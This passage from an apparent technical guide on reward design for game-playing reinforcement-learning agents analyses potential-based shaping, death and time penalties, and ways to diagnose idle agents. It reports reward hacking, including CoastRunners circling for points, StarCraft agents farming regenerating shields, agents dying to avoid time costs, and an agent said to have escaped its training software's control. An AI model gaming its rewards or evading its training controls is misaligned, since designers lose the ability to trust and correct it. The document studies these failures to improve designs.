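Adding a constant to the potential causes a similar problem. If the potential in the tree example were 200 minus the distance, every position would rank as before. But the first step towards the tree would earn 0.99 × 196 − 195, or −0.96, and the final step would earn −199, because the potential must drop to zero when the episode ends. The best policy is still to walk to the tree, but an agent would struggle to find it early in learning.

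Müller and Kudenko exploit this sensitivity by choosing the constant to suit the agent's initial estimates and the game's own rewards. They tried this on Mountain Car, using the car's speed as the potential. In this standard test, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill and loses 1 point per step. Of the constants they tried, only two produced agents that solved the task reliably, and the better one cancelled the 1-point loss. On a grid with the same loss per step, the right constant helped the agent learn very quickly in some runs. In others, the agent got stuck returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time, because the constant had made any ending look attractive.

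Potential-based shaping also cannot give the agent a reason to reach the goal. Müller and Kudenko point out that this reason has to come from the original reward. If the tree in the example were worth nothing, walking to it, pacing and standing still would all have a return of 5.

### Two loops that paid

CoastRunners, the boat race mentioned earlier, shows what can happen without this protection. The game gives players points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way,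 but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The targets probably work well enough for people, who know they are supposed to finish the race. But the agent earned points for hitting a target and was not penalized for circling back to it, as with the bicycle. If each target had appeared only once, the lagoon would soon have had none left. A designer could also have used the fraction of the course completed as a potential and given a separate reward for finishing. Circling the lagoon would then have earned no more than any other run that didn't finish.

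The StarCraft II agents described earlier exploited a reward that the researchers had added, letting enemy shields recover so that they could damage them again. Dharna and colleagues report that the agents earned reward for any loss of an enemy's hit points or shield points, and that the trick worked against the Protoss, the race whose shields grow back.

Here too, the reward function counted changes in only one direction. If an enemy had a 50-point shield, the agents could earn 50 points for destroying it, lose nothing while it grew back, and then earn another 50 for destroying it again. If the potential had been minus the enemy's remaining hit points and shields, the agents would have lost about 50 points as the shield recovered. They would have needed a separate reward for winning, because the potential must return to zero at the end of the battle. After the researchers patched the exploit,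 the agents found the way to escape the training software's control described earlier.

### The case for ordinary shaping

Despite these failures, many designers still use shaping rewards that aren't guaranteed to preserve the best policy, partly because they are convenient. Rewarding an agent for picking up coal takes one line of code, whereas a potential function needs a sensible value in every state and special treatment whenever an episode ends.

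Ordinary intermediate rewards have also worked well. OpenAI's VPT agent and DreamerV3 both reached diamonds in Minecraft with item rewards that were not potential-based, since the agent kept its reward after using up an item. If VPT's designers had turned their list of items into a potential and kept only the diamond pickaxe as the real goal, an agent that made an iron pickaxe and then ran out of time would have finished with the same return as one that stood still. Equal returns would have been faithful to the goal, but the best version of the agent made a diamond pickaxe in only 2.5% of episodes, so good and bad play would seldom have earned different returns.

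Caps provided some of the protection that a potential function would have given. If each item earns a reward only a limited number of times, an agent can't collect unlimited reward by repeating a loop. But a cap doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Depending on the size of the rewards, an agent may still do better by safely collecting items with smaller rewards than by risking its life for a diamond.

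The most direct comparison of ordinary and potential-based shaping comes from robotics. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, with extra rewards for keeping its body upright, at the right height and with its legs in similar positions. Ordinary shaping rewarded the robot for being in a good posture, while potential-based shaping rewarded it for improving its posture. The potential-based version learned only marginally faster, but it was much less sensitive to the size of the extra rewards, so it needed less tuning. Jeon and colleagues also observe that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on ordinary shaping.

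Even their potential-based version does not strictly guarantee that the best policy stays the same. They found that training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping formula, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead. This adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the proper shaping reward at each step, which is 1% of the potential with their discount factor of 0.99. In the tree example, the formula adds 1 for a step forward and subtracts 1 for a step back. The change is harmless there, but it could matter if the potential were large compared with the real rewards, because the agent would gain by staying in high-potential states.

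Ordinary shaping can do harm despite its many successes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found shaping rewards in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which is reasonable most of the time but discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The first of the eight checks they propose for reward functions is for unsafe shaping. They warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, so a designer who looks only at learning speed will not notice the problem.

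The same trade-off appears when developers train language models with added rewards for things like the length or format of an answer. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that each added reward gives the model something new to exploit.

Knox and colleagues recommend defining the real reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting the return from each. Jeon and colleagues similarly compared their robots on the original rewards alone. In the tree example, reporting the return from the original reward would have revealed the agent's pacing immediately, because that return would have stayed at zero while the total climbed towards 50.

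An ordinary reward is usually good enough for an event that can happen only once, such as obtaining the first iron ingot, provided that the designer has checked the amounts. The potential-based form is most useful for quantities that can go down as well as up, such as distance, health or an enemy's shields, because an agent can raise these repeatedly.

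## Setting penalties for death, damage and time

Open-world games are dangerous, so a designer who wants the agent to stay alive will often add penalties for death and damage, and may add a small penalty for each step to discourage delay. These penalties have to be set relative to everything else the agent can earn. If the death penalty is too large, the agent hides, and if the step penalty is too large, the agent can score higher by dying early than by continuing to play.

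### When a trip is worth the risk

Suppose an agent in a sealed shelter can either stay there or go out exploring for a while. The choice depends on five quantities:

- G is the reward the agent expects to collect on the trip.
- H is the reward it would earn by hiding for the same length of time.
- p is the chance that it dies on the trip.
- D is the death penalty, written as a positive number.
- V is the value of the life that death would cut short, meaning the return the agent could expect afterwards if it survived.

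An agent that hides earns H and then V. An agent that goes out earns G, and then either survives to earn V or dies and pays D. Going out is therefore better when:

G + (1 − p)V − pD > H + V

Subtracting V from both sides and rearranging gives:

G > H + p(D + V)

This assumes that hiding is completely safe, and that an agent that survives the trip has the same prospects as one that hid.

An agent that dies loses V, the value of the rest of its life, even when the death penalty D is zero. Suppose V is 100, the trip is worth G = 20 and hiding is worth H = 0. With no death penalty, the agent should go out only if its risk of dying is below 20%. A death penalty of 300 lowers that limit to 5%. The limit, (G − H)/(D + V), is called the indifference point and is useful for checking a finished reward function.

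Whether a separate death penalty matters much depends on how much future reward an agent loses by dying, and so on the discount factor. In *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Phan and colleagues (2019) trained simulated fish to avoid a predator. Each fish earned 1 for every step it lived and lost 1,000 if the predator caught it. Episodes lasted up to 10,000 steps and the discount factor was 0.999999, so a fish caught at the start lost almost 10,000 points of future reward, about ten times the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.999, the lost future reward could not have exceeded 1,000, and the penalty would have made up at least half of the total loss from dying.

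The fish learned to swim in groups because several fish close together could distract the predator, even though the reward function had no term for grouping. But these fish had no obstacles to hide behind and could not stop moving. In Minecraft, an agent with the same reward function could dig a hole and stay in it.

Some games make hiding dangerous too. If q is the chance of dying while hiding, the condition becomes:

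G > H + (p − q)(D + V)

When hiding is riskier than going out, a larger death penalty pushes the agent outdoors. Crafter eventually creates this situation, because food, water and rest run down and the player loses health when any of them reaches zero. Hafner points out that players in earlier test environments could often survive by doing nothing.

G and p also depend on the agent's current skill. A beginner finds little and dies often, so a penalty that suits a skilled agent may teach a beginner to hide. It then gets little of the practice it needs to make going out worthwhile.

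### Halving a penalty in a combat game

The clearest example of an excessive penalty comes from a small combat game. In *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning*, Mukherji, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a grid with a base for each side and mountains that block movement. Each agent has three bullets, and a side wins by reaching the enemy base or eliminating the enemy.

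In the final reward function, an agent earned 250 points if it won and lost 250 if it was beaten. Hitting an opponent earned it 400, while getting shot lost it 200 and each ordinary action lost it 2. The researchers originally set a penalty of 400 for being shot, but the agent hid behind the mountains instead of trying to win. After they halved the penalty, it learned what they call a more balanced policy. They give no win rates for the two versions, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

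The original penalty for being shot was 400 points, more than the penalty for losing the game. Suppose, for simplicity, that an attack ends either in a 250-point win or in being shot, and that hiding scores zero. The agent should attack if its risk of being shot is below 38% with the original penalty, or below 56% with the smaller one. In the actual game, hiding both lost points and left the base undefended, so these thresholds would differ.

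A penalty for trying to shoot without ammunition caused a similar problem. When the penalty was large, the agent stopped shooting, so Mukherji and colleagues reduced it to 10. One likely reason is that the agent observed both agents' positions and the enemy's bullets in flight, but not its own remaining ammunition. It could not tell which shots would be penalized, so it could only be sure of avoiding the penalty by never shooting. Designers should check that an agent can observe whatever distinguishes a penalized action from a harmless one.

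### A Minecraft agent trained to survive

In 2025, a group of researchers retrained VPT to survive and explore. They began with the version that OpenAI had already trained to make diamond pickaxes, because it could find its way around and gather materials. Their reward function was:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step alive | 0.0002 |
| Discovering a new chunk, here an area of 4 by 4 blocks | 2 |
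| Discovering a new biome, such as a desert | 100 |
| Each point of damage | −2 |
| Death | −300 |

The researchers also started 70% of episodes at night to give agents more practice in the dark. Monsters appear at night, so agents die more often then, and each death resets the game. If an agent always restarted at dawn and died two minutes after nightfall, it would spend only about 16% of its practice at night, although night takes up about 40% of Minecraft's day.

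The calculations below use the earlier formula to check the amounts in the table, assuming that the researchers kept VPT's discount factor of 0.999.

A death cancels the reward for 150 new chunks. If V and H are both close to zero, a trip that reveals ten chunks, earning 20 points, justifies a risk of death of up to 20/300, or about 6.7%. For an agent that could keep finding a new chunk every 20 steps, V would be about 99 points, which lowers the limit to 5%. Damage makes trips even less attractive, since losing ten health points, half of a Minecraft player's total, cancels the reward for ten chunks. The biome reward raises the limit, so a trip certain to reach a new biome would justify a risk of death of up to a third, again ignoring V and H.

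The alive bonus hardly matters. Even if the agent lived forever, the bonus would have a discounted value of 0.0002/(1 − 0.999) = 0.2, a tenth of the reward for one chunk. If an agent trained on this reward function stayed in a hole, the penalties would be a much more likely cause than the bonus.

Discounting also shrinks the penalty for a distant death. A death 3,000 steps (two and a half minutes) away counts as about −15. With ten minutes of daylight left, a death at nightfall counts as only about −0.002, so the agent has almost no reason to prepare a shelter. Starting at night may therefore have helped in a second way, by bringing the danger close enough to affect the agent's choices.

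The researchers report that the agent learned to explore new areas, avoid monsters, drowning and falls, and behave differently by day and night. They say it navigated and avoided monsters significantly better than the original agent. However, they give little quantitative evaluation, so it is hard to tell how much longer the agent survived or which rewards accounted for the improvement.

### Charging for damage

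The survival agent lost 2 reward points for each point of damage and earned nothing for healing. An agent that took 3 points of damage on ten occasions, and healed each time, would lose 60 reward points even though it finished in full health. This is reasonable if the designer wants to discourage fighting, but it also discourages fights that the agent can comfortably win.

In Crafter, the agent loses 0.1 reward for each health point lost and earns 0.1 for each one regained. Health is capped at 9 points, so this term changes an episode's total reward by less than a single achievement does. Hafner added no separate death penalty, since an agent that dies has already been penalized for losing health. *CrafterDojo* still used the same values in 2025.

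In Crafter, an agent earns no net reward by injuring itself and then healing. The health term is very close to potential-based shaping, with a potential of 0.1 times the agent's health. This potential drops to zero at death, as the shaping guarantee requires. The only difference is that Crafter leaves out the discount factor, which creates a very small reward for staying healthy.

DreamerV3's reward function for Minecraft is similar but gives health even less weight. The agent loses 0.01 for each heart lost and earns 0.01 for each heart restored. A player has ten hearts, so losing all of them lowers the reward by 0.1, a tenth of the reward for one new item. DreamerV3's designers did not test whether the health term helped.

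With health terms this small, death lowers an agent's total reward mainly by cutting off future rewards. A Crafter agent that is likely to unlock five more achievements therefore has more reason to avoid danger than one that has already done everything it has learned to do. The extra risk-taking late in an episode is often useful in training, but a designer who wants a character to stay alive even when it has few rewards left to earn will need a larger penalty for death.

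### Collecting items without a reward for survival

The researchers who trained the survival agent also tested whether an agent would learn to survive from rewards for collecting items alone. The agent earned 1 point for common items such as dirt and cobblestone, 5 for items such as coal and planks, and 25 for rare materials. It earned nothing for eating, building a shelter or avoiding damage. They expected it to learn these skills anyway, because a dead agent cannot collect anything.

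*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) supports this idea by proving that, under fairly broad conditions, most reward functions have best policies that stay alive and keep the agent's options open. But the proof concerns the best policy, which training may not find. In the experiment, the agent gathered common and rare materials effectively but consistently died from hunger or the dangers of the night.

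The researchers blame the starting model, which had no survival skills to build on, and the indirect link between eating and collecting more items. The first explanation is plausible. Baker and colleagues saw their original foundation model hunt animals, eat berries and kill zombies at night, but the researchers started from the later version trained to make diamond pickaxes. That training used ten-minute episodes, each in a new world. A new Minecraft world normally begins at dawn and stays light for a little over ten minutes, so the agent would have had almost no practice in the dark.

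Discounting could also explain the result. Suppose the agent picks up one common item every two seconds. With VPT's discount factor, its discounted future reward is about 25 points, and losing all reward from 12,000 steps onward would lower that total by only about 0.00015 points. Stopping to build a shelter in the morning would then be a poor choice under the reward function, even for an agent that knew how. A higher discount factor or more episodes starting at dusk would help show whether the agent lacked the skill or had too little reason to use it.

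### When dying is cheaper than waiting

In a third experiment, the researchers tried to teach the agent to make an iron sword. They divided the task into five phases, each rewarding different materials, and started each phase with the model from the previous one. In every phase, the agent lost 50 points for dying and 0.1 for every tick (one step of the game). The researchers reasoned that this gave the agent no incentive to do anything but the current subtask.

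If death ends the episode, an agent that cannot find the next material does better by jumping off a cliff than by idling (choosing the null action on every step). With VPT's discount factor of 0.999, losing 0.1 per tick forever is worth −0.1/(1 − 0.999), or −100, while dying immediately is worth −50. A time limit of 10,000 ticks would barely change the comparison.

Even an agent that can succeed may do better by dying. Suppose it needs 2,000 steps, or 100 seconds, to get the next material, and success ends the episode. The time penalty over those steps is worth about −86, so the reward for the material would have to exceed about 270 for getting it to be better than dying.

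In general, dying immediately beats idling forever when:

D < c/(1 − γ)

Here c is the penalty for each step. The designers could have removed this incentive by raising the penalty for death above 100 or lowering the time penalty below 0.05 per tick. They do not report that their agents killed themselves deliberately, so this flaw in the reward function may never have shown up in training.

They report that the agent made no meaningful progress and either kept to its original behaviour or deteriorated into random wandering. They suggest that it had become a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. On this account, the agent had learned goals from imitating people and kept pursuing them despite the new rewards.

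One simpler explanation involves the penalty that this kind of training usually applies when an agent moves too far from an earlier policy, which is meant to stop it from losing skills before they become useful. Baker and colleagues found that a strong penalty prevented VPT from learning to maximize reward, while a weak one failed to protect its skills. The researchers saw much the same two outcomes. They tried penalties and learning rates across several orders of magnitude, which makes a single badly chosen setting less likely. But Baker and colleagues started with a fairly strong penalty and gradually weakened it, and their agent learned to do a great deal that it couldn't do at first.

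The amount of practice may matter more. The researchers describe training each phase on 10,000 ticks in ten simultaneous copies of the game. If that was all the practice in a phase, it came to at most 100,000 steps, compared with about 16.8 billion for VPT. The agent also had to find each material before it could learn from the reward, and the researchers acknowledge that it was unlikely to find them by chance.

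An agent can therefore keep its old habits without having any goal of its own. Better evidence for a mesa-optimizer would be an agent that pursued the same goal by new means when its usual route was blocked. The researchers did not report such a test.

### Why adding a constant changes behaviour

A cost of time is the same as adding a negative constant to every reward, and an alive bonus is the same as adding a positive one. In a game that never ends, neither would change the best policy, because every policy's return would rise or fall by the same amount. When death ends the episode, the constant applies only while the agent is alive. Over T steps, a constant c adds:

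c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

A positive constant therefore rewards long lives and a negative one rewards short lives. Suppose an agent can make a dangerous trip that earns 10 points on its hundredth step and then kills it. It can also hide forever or die on its first step, and neither earns anything. With a discount factor of 0.999, the returns are:

| Behaviour | No constant | 0.1 added to every reward | 0.1 subtracted from every reward |
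|---|---|---|---|
| Make the trip, then die | 9.06 | 18.58 | −0.46 |
| Hide forever | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Die on the first step | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The best choice is the trip in the first column, hiding in the second and immediate death in the third. But multiplying every reward by the same positive number would not change the ranking.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this result in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They studied AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, and a variant that already knows how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no more actions. For an agent that maximizes its return, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever.

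The variant that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value. If all its rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can. Death keeps a value of zero whatever the reward range, so shifting the rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) revisit this interpretation of death for agents with a wider range of goals in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

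Martin and colleagues note that these ideal agents cannot be built and that real ones may behave differently. AIXI, for example, has only one life. It never observes its own death, so each danger it survives makes it more confident that the world is safe. A game-playing agent, by contrast, can learn from thousands of deaths. But the table shows that the effect of a constant doesn't depend on the agent being ideal.

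Potential-based shaping theory leads to the same conclusion. Müller and Kudenko explain that adding a constant c to the reward at every step is equivalent to using a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. Since the potential must be zero when an episode ends, the constant on the last step has to become c/(1 − γ). For a penalty of 0.1 per tick, this gives a penalty of 100 for dying, which is exactly the level at which the iron-sword agent would have gained nothing by dying instead of idling.

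Constants can also enter a reward function by accident. When a program learns rewards from people's preferences between clips of equal length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which clip is preferred, so the preferences can't determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a similar ambiguity that can change whether ending an episode is desirable. One remedy in the paper is to follow each finished episode with an endless series of zero-reward steps, which fixes the value of ending.

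### When the character comes back to life

Minecraft players do not normally stay dead. They drop what they were carrying and reappear at their bed or near where they began. If training continues after a death, the agent still has a future, and the condition for going out becomes:

G > H + p(D + V − V′)

V′ is the value of continuing from where the character reappears. When the character dies, the agent loses only the difference between the value of its state before death and V′. The agent also can't escape a time penalty by dying, because the penalty continues after the character reappears.

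Dying can greatly reduce an agent's future reward even without an explicit penalty. VPT's reward function has no death penalty, but an agent that dies with an iron pickaxe may have to make another before it can mine diamonds. It earns nothing for the replacement, because the reward for iron pickaxes is capped at one per episode. An agent with an empty inventory loses much less by dying, so it has less reason to avoid risks.

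If V′ is larger than V, an agent without a death penalty benefits from dying. Turner mentions a video game agent that died on purpose before reaching a level where points were harder to score at first. The Gemini agents that defeated the Ender Dragon also used death to their advantage, though they had no reward function. Faldor and colleagues report that the agents jumped into the void to get back to their beds from the End, the dragon's home. Once, when the dragon got stuck, all four agents jumped within six minutes of one another to reset it, which happens after every player has left the End.

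One of the same agents drowned while carrying all twelve items needed to open the portal to the End, and a teammate recovered them two and a half minutes before they would have disappeared. A single fixed death penalty would be the same for that death, which risked losing all twelve items, as for a useful jump into the void. If the designer cares about losing equipment, a potential based on what the agent is carrying would reflect the difference better.

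A character usually respawns with full health. If the program counts this as healing, a Crafter-style health term rewards the refill and cancels the penalty for the health lost in dying. The designer should either exclude the refill from the health term or add a separate death penalty.

Researchers handle death differently, so results for the same task may not be comparable. Ryu and colleagues explain that tests of VPT and Dreamer 4 let the player reappear after dying, while tests of DreamerV3 end at the first death or after 30 minutes. When they rescored 128 hour-long episodes of their own agent, Mirror, under DreamerV3's rules, 48 ended early because the agent had died. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) lets its Minecraft agent reappear without its items, so that every test lasts equally long and early deaths do not distort the measurement of when tasks finish.

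That is a sensible choice for measuring how well an agent completes tasks. But for a character that is supposed to stay alive, it can hide the most important failure, so the designer should report the number of deaths alongside the success rate. The designer should also train the agent under the same rule for death that it will face in use, because an agent that always respawned during training may have learned to treat death as a minor setback.

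## Diagnosing an agent that hides or stands still

An agent that spends every episode in a hole may have found the best policy for its reward function, or it may have failed to learn a better one. The table lists five possible causes, with a test for each.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding earns the highest return | Score a scripted hiding policy and a competent one | Hiding scores at least as well |
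| The agent met penalties before rewards | Remove the penalty and retrain | The agent becomes active and finds rewards |
| No reward is within reach | Start episodes near a reward | The agent learns from the new start but not from the usual one |
| The agent copied idleness from human play | Count null actions before reinforcement learning starts | The agent idles far more than people do |
| The action format favours doing nothing | Count null actions under another format | The count falls although the training data are the same |

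Checking the agent's estimate of the reward it would get outside also helps to separate the first two causes. Neither this check nor counting null actions requires retraining, so a designer whose training runs are expensive may want to do both early.

### Scoring a hiding policy and a competent one

The designer writes a short program that hides, then runs it under the full reward function. In Minecraft, the program could dig three blocks down, cover the hole and do nothing. A program that plays competently is harder to write, but a recording of a person playing can be used for comparison if the reward function can score it. Both runs should use the episode length and discount factor from training.

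If hiding scores at least as well as competent play, the designer should change the reward function, and the venture-or-hide condition in the previous section shows which amounts matter. If competent play scores higher, the agent has failed to learn, and the remaining tests help find out why.

In a standard robotics test, a simulated humanoid is supposed to walk forward, and it earns a bonus of 5 for every timestep it stays upright. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) points out that a robot that stands still for a full episode of 1,000 timesteps therefore scores nearly 5,000. Earlier researchers had treated a score of 2,500 as success, which a robot could reach by standing still for about 500 timesteps. The paper set its own threshold at 6,000.

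The paper's training method produced robots that stood still for the whole episode. A robot that walks well can score higher, at more than 6,000 points, but a beginner that tries to walk usually falls and loses 5 points for every remaining step. The robots were probably stuck at a local optimum, a policy that any small change makes worse even though a very different policy would be better.

### Removing the penalty and retraining

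The researchers then subtracted the bonus during training and restored it only for the final scoring. With the bonus removed from training, their best methods produced humanoids that scored above 6,000. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) reports the same standing-still behaviour with another training method, and its researchers also subtracted the bonus.

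A survival bonus works much like a death penalty, since an agent that ends the episode early loses the rest of the bonus. Similarly, the combat agents described earlier hid behind mountains until the researchers halved the penalty for being shot. If an agent becomes active after a term is removed or reduced, that term was keeping it passive.

But leaving the term out permanently may be a mistake. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for a simulated two-legged walker, excluding the bonus from the scores used to compare them. A bonus of 1 worked best by a wide margin. With 0, the walker struggled too much to discover a basic gait, and with 5, it collected the bonus and neglected everything else.

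Small penalties can also stop an agent from trying if it meets them before it meets any reward. The continuous version of Mountain Car, the hill-climbing test described earlier, shows how. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* gives the current values. The car chooses a force a between −1 and 1, pays 0.1 × a² on each step, and earns 100 for reaching the goal. An episode lasts at most 999 steps. The undiscounted returns are:

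| Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|
| Use full force and reach the goal on step 100 | 90 |
| Stand still | 0 |
| Use full force and never reach the goal | −99.9 |

The reward function ranks these policies sensibly, but until the car has reached the goal, all its experience favours pushing less. *GEP-PG* (2018) explains that common learning methods succeed here only if the agent reaches the goal soon enough for the 100-point reward to outweigh its growing tendency to stop accelerating. In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019), the trained policies left the car either at the goal or motionless at the bottom of the valley. Even with one form of potential-based help, the car reached the goal in only 40% of trials.

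*Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) tested a random policy on a version of this task that continues after the car reaches the goal. The policy pushed at full force in a random direction for ten steps at a time and reached the goal region in 72% of episodes, so the goal is not hard to find for a car that keeps moving. If a trained agent finds rewards less often than a random policy does, it has probably learned to stop trying, and the designer should look for a penalty it could avoid by doing nothing. Once the agent earns the reward reliably without the penalty, the designer can gradually bring the penalty back.

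### Starting episodes near a reward

An agent may also be idle because nothing it does changes its return. To test this, the designer starts some episodes close to a reward. A Minecraft agent could begin holding an iron pickaxe with a diamond in front of it. If it learns to mine the diamond but still does nothing from the usual starting point, the rewards are too far apart. The designer can then gradually move the starting point back or add rewards along the way.

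If the agent does not learn even with the diamond in front of it, the main problem is something other than the distance to the reward. The agent may be unable to see what it needs to, its action format may make mining very unlikely, or the training code may have a bug.

It also helps to look at when the idleness began. An agent that was active early in training and later became idle may need a reason to explore (see the next section). *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* describes agents that plan with a learned model of the game and normally give extra weight to actions that would teach them something. Without that weight, agents reached the goal in the first episode in 5 of 10 runs, while their models were still random, but none reached it after the second episode. Their early success came from errors in their models, and they stopped exploring once the models became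 accurate.

### Counting null actions

Many Minecraft agents first learn to imitate people, and people are often idle. Baker and colleagues found that the null action, a step with no key press or mouse movement, accounted for 35% of human players' actions. Players were waiting for something in the game to finish, pausing between actions, or fetching a glass of water. For the model that imitated them, the share was often above 95%.

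Baker and colleagues do not explain why the model exaggerated the habit. One likely reason is that once the model pauses, it tends to stay paused. A player waiting for a furnace knows when to move again, but the model's input is a nearly motionless picture, and human players usually follow a motionless moment by staying still a little longer. If the model's active stretches were as long as a person's, its pauses would have to be about 35 times as long as a person's to raise the share of null actions from 35% to 95%, so a half-second pause would last about 18 seconds.

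The researchers' remedy was to delete null actions from the training data. They compared four treatments:

- keeping every null action
- deleting every null action
- deleting only runs of 3 or more in a row
- deleting only runs of 21 or more, which is just over a second of play

Filtering out null actions generally helped, and it increased every crafting rate that Baker and colleagues measured. Deleting runs of 3 or more null actions worked slightly better than the other two filters. Very short pauses may be worth keeping because some are part of an action. A double click, for example, needs a step between clicks when the button is up. Early experiments had favoured deleting every null action, and Baker and colleagues found the better setting only after training their largest models. They did not have the computing power to repeat the training.

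The action format also mattered. The original format was "factored", meaning that the model pressed each key independently of the others. In an example from Baker and colleagues, people in a given situation move forward and attack half of the time, and move left and drop an item the other half. The best a factored model can do is press each of the four keys with 50% probability. It then produces one of the two human combinations only 2 times in 16, and once in 16 it presses nothing, which no human did.

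The problem gets worse with more keys. If people always pressed exactly one of ten keys, each equally often, a factored model would press none of them about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

In the replacement format, the model makes a single choice that covers both which permitted combination of keys to press and whether to move the mouse. If the mouse moves, the model then chooses where. To keep the list manageable, the researchers excluded combinations that make no sense, such as moving forward and backward at once, but more than 8,000 remained. The two formats produced fairly similar results in the game, but the factored model chose far more null actions. Neither model's training data contained any null actions, so the format itself must have caused the factored model's idleness.

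A designer who starts from a pretrained policy should count null actions before reinforcement learning begins. If the policy is already idle, the new reward function cannot be the cause. Training with the new reward may also be slow to fix the idleness, because the usual penalty for moving too far from the pretrained policy discourages changes to its bad habits too.

A low count of null actions does not prove that the agent is doing anything useful. An agent in a hole can look around or jump on every step, so the designer should also count the steps on which its position and inventory stay the same.

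### Inspecting the value of leaving shelter

The designer can save a game while the agent is sitting in its shelter and read the agent's estimate of its future return. The designer then moves the character outside, reads the estimate again, lets the agent play on from there many times and records the actual returns.

Suppose the estimated return is 12 inside the shelter and 4 outside. If the agent earns about 4 when it starts outside, the estimate is accurate. Staying in is sensible for an agent with so little skill, and it needs practice outdoors or a gentler start. If it earns about 15, the estimate is too low. The agent may have died outside often early in training and not gone out enough since then to correct the estimate. Forcing some episodes to start outdoors should help in both cases.

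If a competent player starting from the same spot also earns less than 12, the reward function probably favours the shelter.

Value estimates from very early in training mean little. Baker and colleagues, for instance, started all of VPT's value estimates at zero because random ones could damage the policy in the first updates.

### The dark-room problem

Some reward functions favour staying in a quiet spot even if they have no term for danger. The clearest example is a reward for predictable surroundings, which comes from a neuroscience theory that living things act to minimize surprise, a measure of how improbable an observation is. Critics of the theory asked why animals don't find a dark, unchanging room and stay there.

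*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the objection as a three-way conversation. Thornton argues that if surprise depends only on how often an agent has received each kind of sensory data, the nearest dark room will always be the best choice. Friston, who developed the theory, replies that surprise depends on what the agent expects. An animal that has evolved to expect food, light and company would find a dark room very surprising and would leave. Clark finds this a little too accommodating, because almost any behaviour can count as minimizing surprise given suitable expectations. Friston's reply still leaves the designer of a game-playing agent with a problem, because they must choose the agent's expectations instead of its rewards.

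Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, turned surprise minimization into a working reward function. After each step, the program compares the new state with a simple statistical model of the states already seen in that episode, and pays:

r = log p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability that the model assigns to the new state s. The agent receives a reward of −0.69 for reaching a state with a probability of 0.5 and −4.61 for one with a probability of 0.01, so it does best by keeping its surroundings familiar.

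In a game where nothing happens unless the agent acts, rewarding it for minimizing surprise teaches it to do nothing, as critics of the theory would expect. The surprise-minimizing agent in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) learned to stand in place in an unchanging maze. It also scored zero on Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. But in a game where butterflies flew about at random, the same reward taught the agent to catch them, since a caught butterfly can't cause any more surprises.

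Berseth and colleagues chose games of this second type, which they call unstable because unexpected things happen even when the agent does nothing useful. In Tetris, pieces keep falling and fill the board in changing patterns unless the player clears rows. Their agent learned to play a small version of the game almost perfectly, with no reward for clearing rows and no penalty for losing. In two scenarios based on the shooter Doom, it learned to avoid fireballs.

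The agent can accept some surprise now to have less later. In the game HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, and a safe room lies behind doors that move between episodes. With only the reward for low surprise, the agent did not explore enough to find the room. It learned to search for the doors after the researchers added a reward for visiting new places.

Berseth and colleagues also had to keep agents from ending episodes early. Agents in the Doom scenarios learned to do this as soon as possible because a new episode returned them to a familiar starting scene, so the researchers made the character invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents could quickly stack the pieces into a single tower and lose, so the researchers cleared the board after a loss and let the episode continue. The Tetris reward is also never above zero, which gives an agent another reason to finish early, as the previous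 section showed for time penalties.

In Minecraft, an open field at night is unstable, but a sealed hole is very stable and takes only a few seconds to dig. An agent with this reward function would probably dig one. That is fine if the designer wants it to build shelters, and Berseth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a cartoon of a robot building one to escape the weather. A designer who wants more would have to add other rewards or change the agent's expectations. Berseth and colleagues tried a simple version of changing the agent's expectations in Tetris. They filled the statistical model at the start with a pattern they chose, such as a checkerboard, and the agent arranged the pieces to resemble it.

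### Survival agents that kept moving

Two small projects suggest that a reward for staying alive can also produce an active agent when there is nowhere safe to hide. *The Walking Dead*, a student course project, put a Minecraft agent in a closed room of 20 by 20 blocks with two zombies, a creeper and two sheep, and rewarded it for staying alive for up to 200 steps. The agent could only turn left, turn right or move forward, so it could not dig a hiding place. It learned to keep close to the walls and circle the room with the monsters trailing behind it. Its return rose from about −100 to 50, and the average number of monsters within six blocks fell from 0.8 to 0.4.

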